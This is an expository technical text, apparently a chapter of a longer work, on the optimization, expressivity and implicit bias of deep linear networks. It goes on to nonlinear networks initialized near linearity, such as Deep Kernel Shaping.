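If all local minima are global and all saddles are strict, gradient descent with small random disturbances provably finds a global minimum in reasonable time. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) notes that the saddle condition already fails for networks with three weight matrices. Training can also be slow far from any saddle, wherever products of many weights are small.

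A bound on the speed has to include the weights themselves. For white inputs and square layers, the gradient formula gives

$$\tau\,\frac{dE}{dt} \;\le\; -2E \sum_{l=1}^{L} \prod_{j\neq l} \sigma_{\min}(W_j)^2 ,$$

where $E$ is the loss above its minimum and $\sigma_{\min}(W_j)$ is the smallest singular value of $W_j$. Wendin and Altafini give a similar bound for other shapes. They note that it is difficult to apply, because the singular values depend on the path that training takes. It also guarantees nothing if some hidden layer is narrower than both of its neighbours. A proof of fast convergence therefore has to control the weights throughout training.

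One way to keep the end-to-end matrix at full rank is to start with balanced weights and a loss clearly below that of any rank-deficient matrix. Since the loss only falls, the end-to-end matrix can never become singular. Arora and colleagues proved fast convergence under these conditions. According to Du and Hu, however, random weights meet the condition on the loss only with exponentially small probability when the input and output have many dimensions.

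### One unit per layer

*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) analyzed deep linear networks with one unit per layer. Standard random initialization gives each weight a mean of 0 and variance of 1. This preserves the average squared signal, but the average absolute value of a weight is only about 0.80 for Gaussian weights and 0.87 for uniform ones. A long product of such weights is therefore almost always tiny. For 100 Gaussian weights, its typical size is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$.

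The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is exponentially small too. The harder part of the proof is showing that it stays that small throughout a region around the starting point, which gradient descent then has to cross in exponentially small steps. Shamir concludes that, with probability approaching 1 as depth grows, training takes a number of steps exponential in $L$. This holds even if the learning rate grows exponentially with depth, as long as it grows slowly enough.

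Starting all weights close to 1 keeps their initial product from being small, but training can still take a long time. If the target is −1, the product has to change sign, so one of the weights has to pass through zero. Shamir plots a typical run with seven weights, in which all the weights shrink at first and their product falls rapidly towards zero. After a long period with little progress, one weight becomes negative, the others start growing again, and the network reaches the target.

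The length of the slow period can be calculated from the conserved differences between squared weights. Suppose six of the seven weights start at 1 and the square of the seventh starts at 0.99. When the seventh weight reaches zero, the others have fallen to 0.1, because their squares still exceed its square by 0.01. Its gradient is then $0.1^6$, or one millionth. Integrating the equation for the seventh weight gives a crossing time of about 118,000 $\tau$. With thirty weights, the crossing would take more than $10^{27}\,\tau$.

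Shamir proves that training from a near-identity initialization takes time exponential in depth, in general, when the target has the wrong sign. He also proves a nearly matching upper bound for squared error. If the weights differ enough in size, training converges within time exponential in depth, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

Orthogonal initialization does not help at width 1, where each weight starts at either 1 or −1. In half of all random draws, the product of the weights has the wrong sign. Because the weights all have the same absolute value, they then shrink together and end at the saddle at zero.

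Wendin and Altafini list conditions under which the loss falls exponentially with time. These conditions require the layers to be sufficiently unequal, so that their conserved imbalance keeps singular values away from zero. In the chain, a similar argument works if one weight starts smaller in absolute value than all the others. But the guaranteed rate is the product of the differences between the square of each other weight and the square of the smallest, which is only $0.01^6 = 10^{-12}$ per $\tau$ in the example with seven weights. The loss can thus fall exponentially with time while the training time still grows exponentially with depth.

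### Wide Gaussian networks

Du and Hu proved that enough width removes the exponential dependence on depth. Their theorem covers Gaussian starting weights and places no conditions on the data or the target. It holds with high probability if every hidden layer has a width of at least

$$n \;\ge\; C\,L\,r\,\kappa^3\,d_{\text{out}}\,(1+\|\Phi\|^2),$$

apart from logarithmic terms. Here $r$ is the number of dimensions that the training inputs span, $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{xx}$, and $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs. $\Phi$ is the best linear map for the task, $\|\Phi\|$ is its largest singular value, and $C$ is an unspecified constant.

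With a learning rate proportional to $1/L$, the network then gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible loss in a number of steps proportional to $\kappa \ln(1/\epsilon)$. Ordinary linear regression with a single matrix needs the same number, up to a constant factor.

The proof tracks the network's errors on the training examples. As with the neural tangent kernel, each step multiplies the error vector by approximately $I - \eta\Theta_t$, but the kernel matrix $\Theta_t$ may now change from step to step. Du and Hu show that its eigenvalues stay within constant factors of $L/d_{\text{out}}$ times those for a one-layer network, so every component of the error shrinks at a guaranteed rate.

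Bounding the eigenvalues requires partial products of the weight matrices to roughly preserve the lengths of only certain vectors. These are the vectors in the $r$-dimensional span of the training inputs for the forward pass, and the $d_{\text{out}}$-dimensional output errors for the backward pass. A deep Gaussian product distorts most directions at any width, but it nearly preserves the lengths of a few given vectors if $L/n$ is small. The theorem can therefore allow Gaussian weights with a width that grows only in proportion to depth.

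A task is harder when it uses every direction, including those that the starting product almost erases. Shamir trained networks of 25-by-25 matrices on such a task, producing the negative identity, $-I$, at depths from 2 to 8, with 50 runs for each depth and each type of starting weights. Training time from scaled Gaussian weights appeared to grow exponentially with depth, although the networks were always at least three times as wide as they were deep. The formula for the growth rates of singular values implies that the weakest direction shrinks to about a tenth of its size with each layer, which probably explains much of the slowdown. Du and Hu's condition requires a width of at least 10,000 for this task at depth 8, even with $C = 1$.

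The condition is still mild compared with those in the guarantees for nonlinear networks at the time. Du and Hu cite a guarantee for ReLU networks that requires a width proportional to the 30th power of both the depth and the number of training examples. They add that the comparison is not entirely fair, because linear networks are simpler.

### Orthogonal against Gaussian weights

*Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) showed that efficient convergence requires width to grow almost in proportion to depth when the initial weights are Gaussian, but not when they are orthogonal.

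Their negative result concerns Gaussian networks in which every layer, including the input and output, has at most about $L^{1-\gamma}$ units, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 0.9, the loss stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times the sum of the squared targets for a number of steps exponential in $L^\gamma$. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of exactly 0.5 times this sum, so the Gaussian network learns practically nothing in this time.

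Hu and colleagues' proof starts with a single vector. As in the derivation of the log-normal law, each layer multiplies the vector's squared length by an independent factor $\chi^2_n/n$. The square root of this factor averages at most $1 - 0.1/n$, so after $L/10$ layers the expected length is at most $e^{-0.01L/n}$ times the original length. They extend the result to all vectors by covering the unit sphere with a finite set of vectors. It follows that all singular values of every product of at least $L/10$ consecutive matrices are exponentially small.

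The gradient for any layer contains the other $L - 1$ matrices, and at least half of them lie on one side of that layer, so every gradient contains one of these small products. Hu and colleagues show that the products stay small if each weight matrix moves no more than an exponentially small distance. The gradient steps are much smaller than this distance, so the network needs exponentially many of them to leave this neighbourhood.

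For instance, if $\gamma = \tfrac12$, a network with 10,000 layers is about 100 units wide, and the typical length of a signal falls to $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The theorem excludes weights large enough to offset this shrinkage because they would make the expected squared output grow exponentially with depth.

With orthogonal weights, Hu and colleagues prove fast convergence if

$$n \;\ge\; C\,\tilde r\,\kappa^2\left(d_{\text{out}}(1+\|\Phi\|^2) + \ln\frac{r}{\delta}\right)$$

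and if the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. Here $\tilde r$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{xx}$ divided by the largest one, which is never more than $r$, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The depth $L$ does not appear in the condition. With a learning rate proportional to $1/L$, the number of steps again matches that of linear regression with one matrix.

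The proof maintains three statements throughout training:

- The loss has fallen at least at the promised rate.
- Each weight matrix is still close to its starting value.
- All products of consecutive matrices, except the full end-to-end product, have singular values between 0.9 and 1.1, after rescaling.

Each statement helps to prove the others for the next step. If the loss falls at the promised rate, the gradients shrink as well, and the total distance that each matrix moves is limited. Because the learning rate is proportional to $1/L$ and the number of steps does not depend on depth, this distance is at most $K/(L\sqrt n)$ relative to the scale of the matrix. $K$ depends on the task but not on $L$ or $n$. The singular values of a product of up to $L$ matrices can then change by at most

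$$\left(1 + \frac{K}{L\sqrt n}\right)^{L} - 1 \;\le\; e^{K/\sqrt n} - 1 .$$

The depth cancels because a deeper network has more matrices but each moves less. A width of about $110K^2$ keeps the change below 0.1.

The third statement in turn ensures that the loss keeps falling. In the formula for a gradient step, the eigenvalues of the products $B_lB_l^T$ and $F_l^TF_l$ now lie between 0.81 and 1.21. To first order, each layer therefore multiplies every component of the error by a factor between about 0.66 and 1.46, compared with exactly 1 for orthogonal weights. Every part of the error still contributes to the step, and the convergence rate changes only by a constant factor.

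### The experiment and its limits

Hu and colleagues tested both results on networks with widths from 10 to 1000 and depths from 1 to 700. They used 16 random inputs with 1024 entries each and generated ten target values for each input with a random linear map. They trained every combination of width and depth from both kinds of starting weights and compared the loss after 1258 and 10,000 steps with its initial value.

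A sharp boundary in width separated networks that had learned from networks that had not. The required width grew in proportion to depth for Gaussian weights but was about the same at every depth for orthogonal weights.

The experiment supports the predicted dependence on depth better than the predicted widths. All these networks had hidden layers narrower than their 1024-entry input, so they did not meet the conditions of the theorem for orthogonal weights, but many still trained well. Du and Hu's bound for Gaussian weights is also far too high here. At a depth of 100, with 16 input dimensions and 10 outputs, it requires a width of at least 16,000 if $C = 1$.

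The bounds are worse when the input variances are very unequal. If $\kappa$ is 1000, the factor $\kappa^2$ in the condition for orthogonal weights is a million. Pixels near the edges of MNIST images hardly vary, so the theorem cannot fully explain the training times that Saxe and colleagues measured on that dataset. It does prove that the advantage they found can last through training.

The positive theorems also cover only lazy learning, in which the hidden features change little. The proofs rely on every weight matrix staying close to its starting value and the kernel changing by no more than a constant factor. The end-to-end matrix can still reach the solution because the small changes in the $L$ layers add up. The theorems do not apply to rich learning from small weights.

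### Starting from the identity

The identity matrix is orthogonal, so a network whose layers all start at the identity has dynamical isometry at initialization. Unlike a random orthogonal network, its end-to-end matrix always starts as the identity, and whether training succeeds depends on how the identity relates to the target.

Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, studied linear networks with residual connections. They wrote each layer as $I + A_l$ and measured its distance from the identity by the largest singular value of $A_l$. If the target matrix has a positive determinant and the network is deep enough, they proved that there is a solution in which every layer is within

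$$\frac{4\pi + 3\gamma}{L}$$

of the identity. In this formula, $\gamma$ is the largest absolute value of the logarithm of any singular value of the target. The reason is that many layers can share the work. A hundred layers can stretch a direction tenfold if each one stretches it by 2.3%, and they can turn a plane by 180 degrees if each one turns it by 1.8 degrees.

A target with a negative determinant includes a reflection, so small steps from the identity cannot reach it without passing through a singular matrix. Hardt and Ma add an extra input and output, with the sign reversed between them, to make the determinant of the enlarged target positive.

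They then showed that the loss surface has no saddles near the identity. If every $A_l$ has a largest singular value of at most $\rho < 1$, no layer can cancel the identity part and erase an error that passes through it. With white inputs, the squared length of the gradient is at least

$$4L\,(1-\rho)^{2L-2}$$

times the excess loss, where the loss is the squared error without the factor ½. For a fixed $\rho$, this bound shrinks exponentially with depth. But if $\rho$ is $c/L$, the factor $(1-\rho)^{2L-2}$ approaches $e^{-2c}$ and does not vanish. The constant can still be tiny. With $c = 4\pi$, the smallest value that their theorem about solutions allows, it is about $10^{-11}$, although Hardt and Ma did not try to optimize their constants.

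The bound would guarantee convergence if gradient descent stayed in this region, but Hardt and Ma did not prove that it does. Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, studied how the weights evolve when the inputs are white and all layers start at the identity.

If the target is close enough to the identity, the layers move so little that training succeeds in a number of steps polynomial in the depth and the number of dimensions. The proof requires a starting loss below about 0.0007. Training also provably converges for symmetric positive definite targets, which only stretch or shrink space along perpendicular directions. These targets may lie far from the identity, but the depth must exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between their largest and smallest eigenvalues.

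For a positive definite target, each mode has the same input and output pattern, so starting every layer at the identity decouples the modes and gives each a strength of 1. All layers remain equal during training, and each of their eigenvalues moves from 1 to the $L$-th root of the corresponding eigenvalue of the target. No mode starts weak, so training avoids the long delay that a small starting strength causes in deep networks.

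Training fails when a symmetric target has a negative eigenvalue $-\lambda$. The layers again stay equal, so the corresponding eigenvalue of the end-to-end matrix is the $L$-th power of a single number. If $L$ is even, this power cannot be negative, and the loss never falls below $\lambda^2/2$, whatever the learning rate. Pulling the layers back towards the identity during training does not help. If $L$ is odd, training also fails if the method keeps every layer within a distance of 1 of the identity.

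Gradient descent from the identity can fail even when Hardt and Ma's theorem guarantees a solution nearby. One example is the diagonal target whose first two entries are −1 and whose other entries are 1. It rotates one plane by 180 degrees, so its determinant is positive. The layers could reach it by each rotating the plane slightly in the same direction. But the identity and the target are both symmetric, and every gradient step keeps the layers symmetric, so they never start to rotate the plane. The loss starts at 4 and, with an even number of layers, cannot fall below 1.

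Bartlett and colleagues prove that a modified form of gradient descent converges for some asymmetric targets, including rotations by less than 90 degrees. After each gradient step, the method replaces the end-to-end matrix with the nearest one that keeps a minimum component of every vector along its original direction. It then factors this matrix into layers that all have the same singular values. Plain gradient descent has no such guarantee for these targets.

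Random noise in the starting weights breaks the symmetry, but Bartlett and colleagues warn that convergence will be very slow if the noise is too small. Shamir's experiments with the target $-I$ support this. He added independent Gaussian noise to each 25-by-25 identity matrix. The training time appeared to grow exponentially with depth when the noise had a variance of $1/(25L)^2$ per entry, but not when the variance was $1/(25L)$.

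The noise from all layers adds up in the end-to-end matrix, so the difference between the weaker and stronger noise is larger there than in any single layer. At a depth of 8, the weaker noise changes this matrix by about 0.14, measured by the largest singular value of the change. The stronger noise changes it by about 2, as much as adding a scaled Gaussian matrix would, so the network as a whole does not start near the identity even though each layer does.

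Shamir suggests that matrices can avoid the flat region around zero, but a single number has to cross it to change sign. In his further experiments with other targets, exponential training times were not particularly common.

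## What linearity costs in expressivity

Gradient descent can still reach the best linear fit in a deep linear network at depths where many nonlinear networks fail to train. However, a deep linear network can represent only linear functions, no matter how many layers it has.

### One matrix, whatever the depth

The weight matrices of a linear network multiply out to a single matrix $W = W_L \cdots W_1$. Any biases combine into one constant vector $b$, so a single layer can compute the same function, $Wx + b$. The deepest network that Saxe and colleagues trained on MNIST had 99 weight matrices and about 98 million weights, but its end-to-end matrix has only 7840 entries.

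Extra layers can even reduce the set of functions a linear network can represent. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any factor, so a hidden layer with $k$ units limits the end-to-end matrix to rank at most $k$. For example, a linear network that reconstructs 784-pixel images through a layer of 30 units can only output images from a 30-dimensional subspace. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, the network can represent any end-to-end matrix.

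The simplest task beyond a linear network is exclusive or (XOR). The network receives two binary inputs and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Any function of the form $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ satisfies

$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) \;=\; w_1 + w_2 + 2b \;=\; f(0,1) + f(1,0).$$

To separate the two classes, $f$ would have to lie above some threshold $\theta$ for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and below it for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The right side would then be greater than $2\theta$ and the left side less than $2\theta$, although the two are equal. No linear network of any depth or width can therefore solve the task. With squared error, the best linear function outputs ½ for all four inputs. Two ReLU units are enough for an exact solution:

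$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) \;-\; 2\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The exact learning theory leads to the same conclusion. If we code inputs and targets as $-1$ and $1$, the four products of target and input cancel, so $\Sigma_{yx}$ is zero. The task therefore has no modes for a linear network to learn.

Real data often contain a good deal of linear structure. In OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), a linear network with three weight matrices reached 94% accuracy on the MNIST training images and 92% on the test images. The tanh networks of Glorot and Bengio had test errors below 1.8% on the same digits, so the linear network made more than four times as many mistakes. Its low training accuracy suggests that limited expressivity, not just poor generalization, caused these mistakes.

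### What a classifier has to do to similarities

The C map of a wide linear network is the identity, so at initialization the network preserves every similarity between inputs. A useful classifier must change these similarities. It has to give nearly the same output for two sevens in different handwriting, and clearly different outputs for a four and a nine that share most of their pixels.

The C map describes random weights, and training can change similarities even in a linear network. Suppose a network has learned two modes with strengths 3 and 1, and its end-to-end matrix is

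$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The perpendicular inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ stay perpendicular. The inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are also perpendicular, but they become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with a similarity of 0.8. After training, the original similarity alone therefore doesn't determine the similarity of the outputs, which also depends on how the inputs lie relative to the modes.

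Linearity still restricts these changes. In the version of XOR with inputs of $-1$ and $1$, the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ belong to one class, and $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ to the other. A linear map $W$ merges the first pair only if $W(1,1)^T = 0$, and the second only if $W(1,-1)^T = 0$. Only the zero matrix satisfies both conditions, and it also merges the two classes with each other. A nonlinear network can start with nearly the same C map and later map the inputs of each class closer together, if training makes use of its nonlinearity.

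### The "too linear" network

Martens and colleagues constructed a network in which training never does so. They shifted the ReLU by a constant $a$:

$$\phi(u) = \max(0,\, u + a) - a .$$

This function equals $u$ when $u > -a$ and $-a$ otherwise. They chose $a = 10^{100}$ so that every input of practical size falls on the linear part.

On paper, the network is as expressive as an ordinary ReLU network. If a unit's bias is $-a$, its output is

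$$\phi(z - a) = \max(0, z) - a,$$

an ordinary ReLU minus a constant, which the biases of the next layer can cancel. Every function that a ReLU network can compute is therefore available, at the price of biases around $10^{100}$. Gradient descent starts with biases of zero and would have to change its parameters by a factor of about that size. In any realistic amount of time, it trains a linear network.

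Much smaller shifts have almost the same effect at initialization. For inputs with a mean square of 1, the C map of one layer is within 0.0005 of the identity at $a = 3$, by the bound that relates a C map to the nonlinearity of its activation function. At $a = 10$, a Gaussian input falls below $-a$ with a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-24}$. A network with 100 layers of 1000 units computes six billion activations for 60,000 images, and the chance that any of them lands on the flat part is about one in 20 trillion. If none does, every gradient is exactly that of a linear network. Training might still move some activations to the bend at $a = 10$, but it cannot at $a = 10^{100}$.

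On XOR, the shifted network would also get stuck, because it would approach the function that outputs ½ everywhere, where the gradient is zero. All networks with nearby weights are also linear on the four inputs, so none of them has a lower loss. This point is a global minimum for a deep linear network, but a poor local minimum for the shifted network, because the same architecture with other weights solves the task. The theorem that deep linear networks have no poor local minima compares each solution only with other linear functions.

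A C map close to the identity suggests this failure, but the failure can also occur when the C map is far from the identity. For example, Martens and colleagues add 1 to the output of their shifted ReLU and divide by $\sqrt2$. The C map becomes $(c+1)/2$, but the network still computes only linear functions plus a constant. They therefore compare the slopes of the C map at 0 and at 1. The two slopes are equal for an activation function that is linear apart from a constant, and the further their ratio $C'(0)/C'(1)$ falls below 1, the more nonlinear the function is.

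### Rounding as an activation function

In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, a nominally linear network computed nonlinear functions. The nonlinearity came from the limited precision with which computers store numbers. In the standard 32-bit format, the smallest positive number with full precision is $2^{-126}$, or about $10^{-38}$. The software that OpenAI used replaced anything smaller in magnitude with zero, except inside matrix multiplications.

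The network divides its hidden signals by $2^{125}$ and multiplies the output by the same number. A hidden value $z$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ then falls below the limit and becomes zero, while values of larger magnitude are preserved, which gives each hidden unit a nonlinear activation function.

Backpropagation cannot exploit this because the software differentiates the operations as if they were exact. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which change the weights at random and estimate the gradient from how the loss changes. The network then reached more than 99% accuracy on the training images and 96.7% on the test images, compared with 94% and 92% for backpropagation. Researchers at Uber later reported 99% on MNIST for a neural network trained with evolution strategies, given enough computation.

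As with the shifted ReLU, gradient descent failed to find some functions that the network could compute. OpenAI solved this problem by changing the training method.

### Which matrix does training find?

Adding layers to a linear network does not let it represent any new functions, but it can change which function training selects. This matters when many matrices fit the data equally well. A standard example is matrix completion, where the network is trained on some entries of an unknown matrix and tested on the rest. Recommender systems do this when they predict users' ratings from the few items each user has rated.

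Completion is possible only if the matrix has some structure, usually low rank. A $d \times d$ matrix of rank $r$ has $r(2d - r)$ degrees of freedom, a count that *Compressive Sensing* (2026) uses to judge how many measurements a deep linear network needs. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 has 975 degrees of freedom instead of 10,000, so 2000 known entries may be enough. Training a single weight matrix by gradient descent cannot exploit this structure, because the loss does not depend on the unobserved entries and they never change.

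In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) trained linear networks with two, three and four matrices on matrix completion, starting from small random weights. Every hidden layer was wide enough not to limit the rank. Networks of all three depths completed matrices of rank 5 and 10 well when they had many entries to learn from. With few entries, the networks with three and four matrices did much better than those with two, and their solutions had lower effective rank, a measure of how many singular values are substantial.

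They explained this with an equation for the singular values $\sigma_r$ of the end-to-end matrix. It holds for balanced weights and needs no decoupled initialization:

$$\tau\,\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = L\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/L}\, g_r .$$

Here $g_r$ measures how strongly the loss drives changes in that singular value. The exponent is the same as for a decoupled mode, so greater depth again widens the gap between large and small singular values.

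A 2-by-2 example shows how much the exponent matters. Suppose both diagonal entries are known to be 1 and the other two are unknown. If every layer starts with $\alpha$ on the diagonal and $\alpha/10$ elsewhere, the end-to-end matrix keeps the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} w & x \\ x & w \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values $w + x$ and $w - x$. The loss pulls equally on both, so $g_1 = g_2 = 1 - w$. Dividing one equation by the other shows what stays constant during training. With one matrix it is the difference between the singular values, and with two it is their ratio. With three matrices, the difference between $\sigma_1^{-1/3}$ and $\sigma_2^{-1/3}$ stays constant, which leaves the smaller value far behind. The table gives the results when $\alpha^L = 0.001$, so that the end-to-end matrix starts at about the same size for every depth.

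| Matrices $L$ | Final unknown entry $x$ | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 1.198 | 0.802 |
| 3 | 0.955 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 1.995 | 0.005 |

All four networks fit the known entries perfectly, but only the deeper two come close to a matrix of rank one. Smaller starting weights would bring them closer, but would not change the result for two matrices. But a low rank does not guarantee the right answer, because a matrix with 2 and ½ as its unknown entries also has rank one and fits the same data.

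In *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, Shin and Yun (2026) exactly solved the family of problems this example comes from. They point out that Arora and colleagues' argument was not fully formal, because it assumed that the singular vectors had stopped moving. Their own explanation is that depth couples the known entries. With two matrices, the upper left entry depends on the first row of $W_2$ and the first column of $W_1$, and the lower right entry depends on the second row and column. These entries share no weights, so the network learns them separately. With three matrices, both entries depend on all the weights in the middle matrix. If every layer starts as a multiple of the identity, the coupling disappears and the network ends at full rank at any depth.

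Gunasekar and colleagues had earlier conjectured that gradient descent on two matrices finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues showed that the main theorem behind the conjecture extends to any depth, so the conjecture can't explain the effect of depth in their experiments. When data were scarce, their networks also reached solutions with lower effective rank but a larger nuclear norm. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports in its overview that later analyses also suggest norms may be insufficient to explain which solution training finds, but do not rule out that training minimizes rank. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) describes training from very small weights as a greedy search that builds up the solution rank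 by rank.

The bias toward low-rank solutions has limits. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025) stress in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* that the solutions are only approximately low-rank. Arora and colleagues cite results that, under certain assumptions, linear networks with one output trained to separate two classes approach the same maximum-margin solution at every depth. The bias can also be harmful. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies a simplified deep classifier in which training often settles on a low-rank solution even though another solution separates the classes by a larger margin.

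### Learning one task after another

Many nonlinear networks get worse at learning new tasks after training on a long series of old ones, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2025), in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, tested whether linear networks share it. They assigned new random labels to a set of MNIST images every 100 passes through the data. A linear classifier could separate the images under all the labels they used. ReLU networks learned the first few tasks much better, but at every depth they eventually fell behind the linear network of the same depth. Linear networks with 1 to 16 layers kept their ability to learn, and some extra depth helped them improve from task to task.

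The accompanying proof covers only networks with diagonal weight matrices. It shows that, with random starting weights, no singular value of the end-to-end matrix gets stuck at exactly zero. This guarantee is weak because a singular value close to zero can still delay learning enormously, as in the chain of seven weights whose product had to change sign. The experiments are better evidence, but they measure only how well a network fits each new training set. When Lewandowski and colleagues randomized the labels of a larger set that was no longer linearly separable, the deep linear network could not fit even one task well.

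Generalization to unseen data is a harder test. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, 2023) trained linear networks to complete a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 10, then one of rank 5. With 2000 known entries, long training on the first task worsened predictions on the second, especially in deeper networks. With 3000 or 4000 known entries, the first task did no lasting harm. A single-layer network was unaffected by the switch, but only because it never learned to predict the unknown entries.

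Lewandowski and colleagues attribute these critical periods to artificial defects in one half of the network. Kleinman and colleagues did temporarily block one of two parallel pathways in another experiment, but that does not explain the matrix completion results, where the whole network trained throughout.

Shin and Yun reached the opposite conclusion about depth. They trained networks on 2000 entries of a rank-5 matrix and then added 1000 more. The deeper networks had already found solutions of fairly low rank from the first 2000, and continuing to train them worked about as well as starting afresh. Networks with two matrices did noticeably worse with pretraining than without it. The disagreement may come partly from when training stopped. Kleinman and colleagues allowed a fixed number of passes for the second task, whereas Shin and Yun continued until the loss fell below a threshold. The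 first tasks also differed. Kleinman and colleagues used a matrix of rank 10, and a network that has learned it correctly has to lose rank for the second task.

Shin and Yun prove that early training can keep a two-layer linear network from later finding a low-rank solution. Suppose each layer starts as a multiple of the identity, and the network learns a 2-by-2 matrix from its diagonal entries, which both equal 1. Both layers become the identity. If the upper right entry is then revealed to be 1, the only rank-one matrix that fits has 1 in the lower left. Continued training fits the new entry exponentially fast, but the network predicts a negative value for the lower left entry. Because the weights are already large, training is lazy and the network stays close to its earlier full-rank solution.

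## Nonlinear networks that start out nearly linear

Several methods try to make deep nonlinear networks as trainable as deep linear ones without restricting them to linear functions. They start every layer close to linear but leave enough nonlinearity for training to build on. Some adjust the weights, while others adjust the activation functions or the connections between layers.

### Early tests with orthogonal weights

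Saxe and colleagues made an early test of this kind in the same paper that solved the linear case. Each layer of their network computed

$$h_l = g\,W_l \tanh(h_{l-1}),$$

where $W_l$ is a random orthogonal matrix and $g$ is a constant gain. They calculated the singular values of the end-to-end Jacobian for a network with 100 layers of 1000 units. With gains below 1, all singular values were extremely small. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1 and $W_l$ preserves lengths, so each layer multiplies every direction by at most $g$, and $0.9^{99}$ is about $3\times10^{-5}$. With gains above 1 the signal survives, but the Jacobian stretches some directions and shrinks others. At $g = 1$, a substantial fraction of the singular values stayed in a moderate range, although the average squared singular value still falls slowly with depth, as $1/L$.

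Pennington and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks with sigmoid-shaped activation functions can achieve dynamical isometry, whereas ReLU networks cannot, even with orthogonal weights. The difference comes from the slopes of the activation functions. In a ReLU layer whose orthogonal matrix is scaled up by $\sqrt2$, half of the squared singular values are 2 and the other half are 0, so their mean is 1 and their variance is 1. In a wide network with independent layers, these variances add up to $L$ over $L$ layers, the same as in a linear network with Gaussian weights. The slope of tanh varies much less when the signals are small. If the units' inputs have a mean square of 0.01, the variances over 100 layers add up to less than 0.1.

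But at an input of 0.1, tanh differs from a straight line by only a third of a percent. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025) object in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* that this approach effectively linearizes the network.

The most striking result of this period came in 2018, when Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional tanh networks with up to 10,000 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The networks had orthogonal starting weights at the edge of chaos, and no normalization layers or skip connections (another name for residual connections). *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (Zhang, Botev and Martens, 2022) reports that these networks trained much more slowly than residual networks of the same depth and generalized worse. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand make the same objection to this result as before, arguing that the networks were practically linear at the start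 and were trained in such small steps that they stayed mostly linear.

We can check the first half of this claim using the starting weights that Martens and colleagues used for tanh networks on Xiao's advice, with a weight variance of $1.01/n$ and a bias variance of about $1.65\times10^{-7}$. The mean squared input of a unit then settles at about 0.005, so a typical input is about 0.07. At that size, tanh differs from a straight line by less than 0.2%, and each layer is almost perfectly linear. But the deviations add up across layers. The second derivative of the C map at 1, which is zero for a linear layer, is about 0.0001 per layer. When the slope at 1 is exactly 1, these second derivatives add, giving 0.01 for 100 layers and 1 for 10,000. Zhang and colleagues later chose values between 0.2 and 0.5 for whole networks. By this measure, a 100-layer network with these weights starts out close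 to linear, while a 10,000-layer network is clearly nonlinear. The calculation does not measure how far training then moves the weights.

### How Deep Kernel Shaping works

The edge-of-chaos method gives every layer the same weight and bias variances, whatever the depth of the network. Deep Kernel Shaping (DKS), which Martens and colleagues introduced in 2021, decides how nonlinear the whole network should be and divides this amount among the layers. It leaves the distribution of the weights alone and transforms the activation function:

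$$\hat\phi(u) = \gamma\,\big(\phi(\alpha u + \beta) + \delta\big).$$

The four constants are the same for all units of a layer, and training does not change them. The previous layer's weights and biases could absorb $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the next layer's could absorb $\gamma$ and $\delta$. The network can therefore represent exactly the same functions as before.

For a plain chain of $L$ layers, the constants have to satisfy four conditions in every layer:

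$$Q(1) = 1, \qquad Q'(1) = 1, \qquad C(0) = 0, \qquad C'(1) = \zeta^{1/L}.$$

The first condition keeps the mean squared activation at 1 if the inputs start there. The second stops small errors in this value from growing from layer to layer. Martens and colleagues tested the second condition in a 50-layer network by varying $Q'(1)$. At 0.95 and 1, the measured signal size stayed near 1 on average, but at 1.01 it quickly drifted away.

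The other two conditions control the nonlinearity. In the power series of the C map, the condition $C(0) = 0$ removes the constant term $b_0$. The slope at 1 is then

$$C'(1) = \sum_k k\,b_k = 1 + b_2 + 2b_3 + 3b_4 + \cdots.$$

The slope equals 1 only if the layer is linear, and every nonlinear component increases it. This argument fails without the condition $C(0) = 0$. A ReLU layer also has a slope of 1, because a large constant term offsets its nonlinear part.

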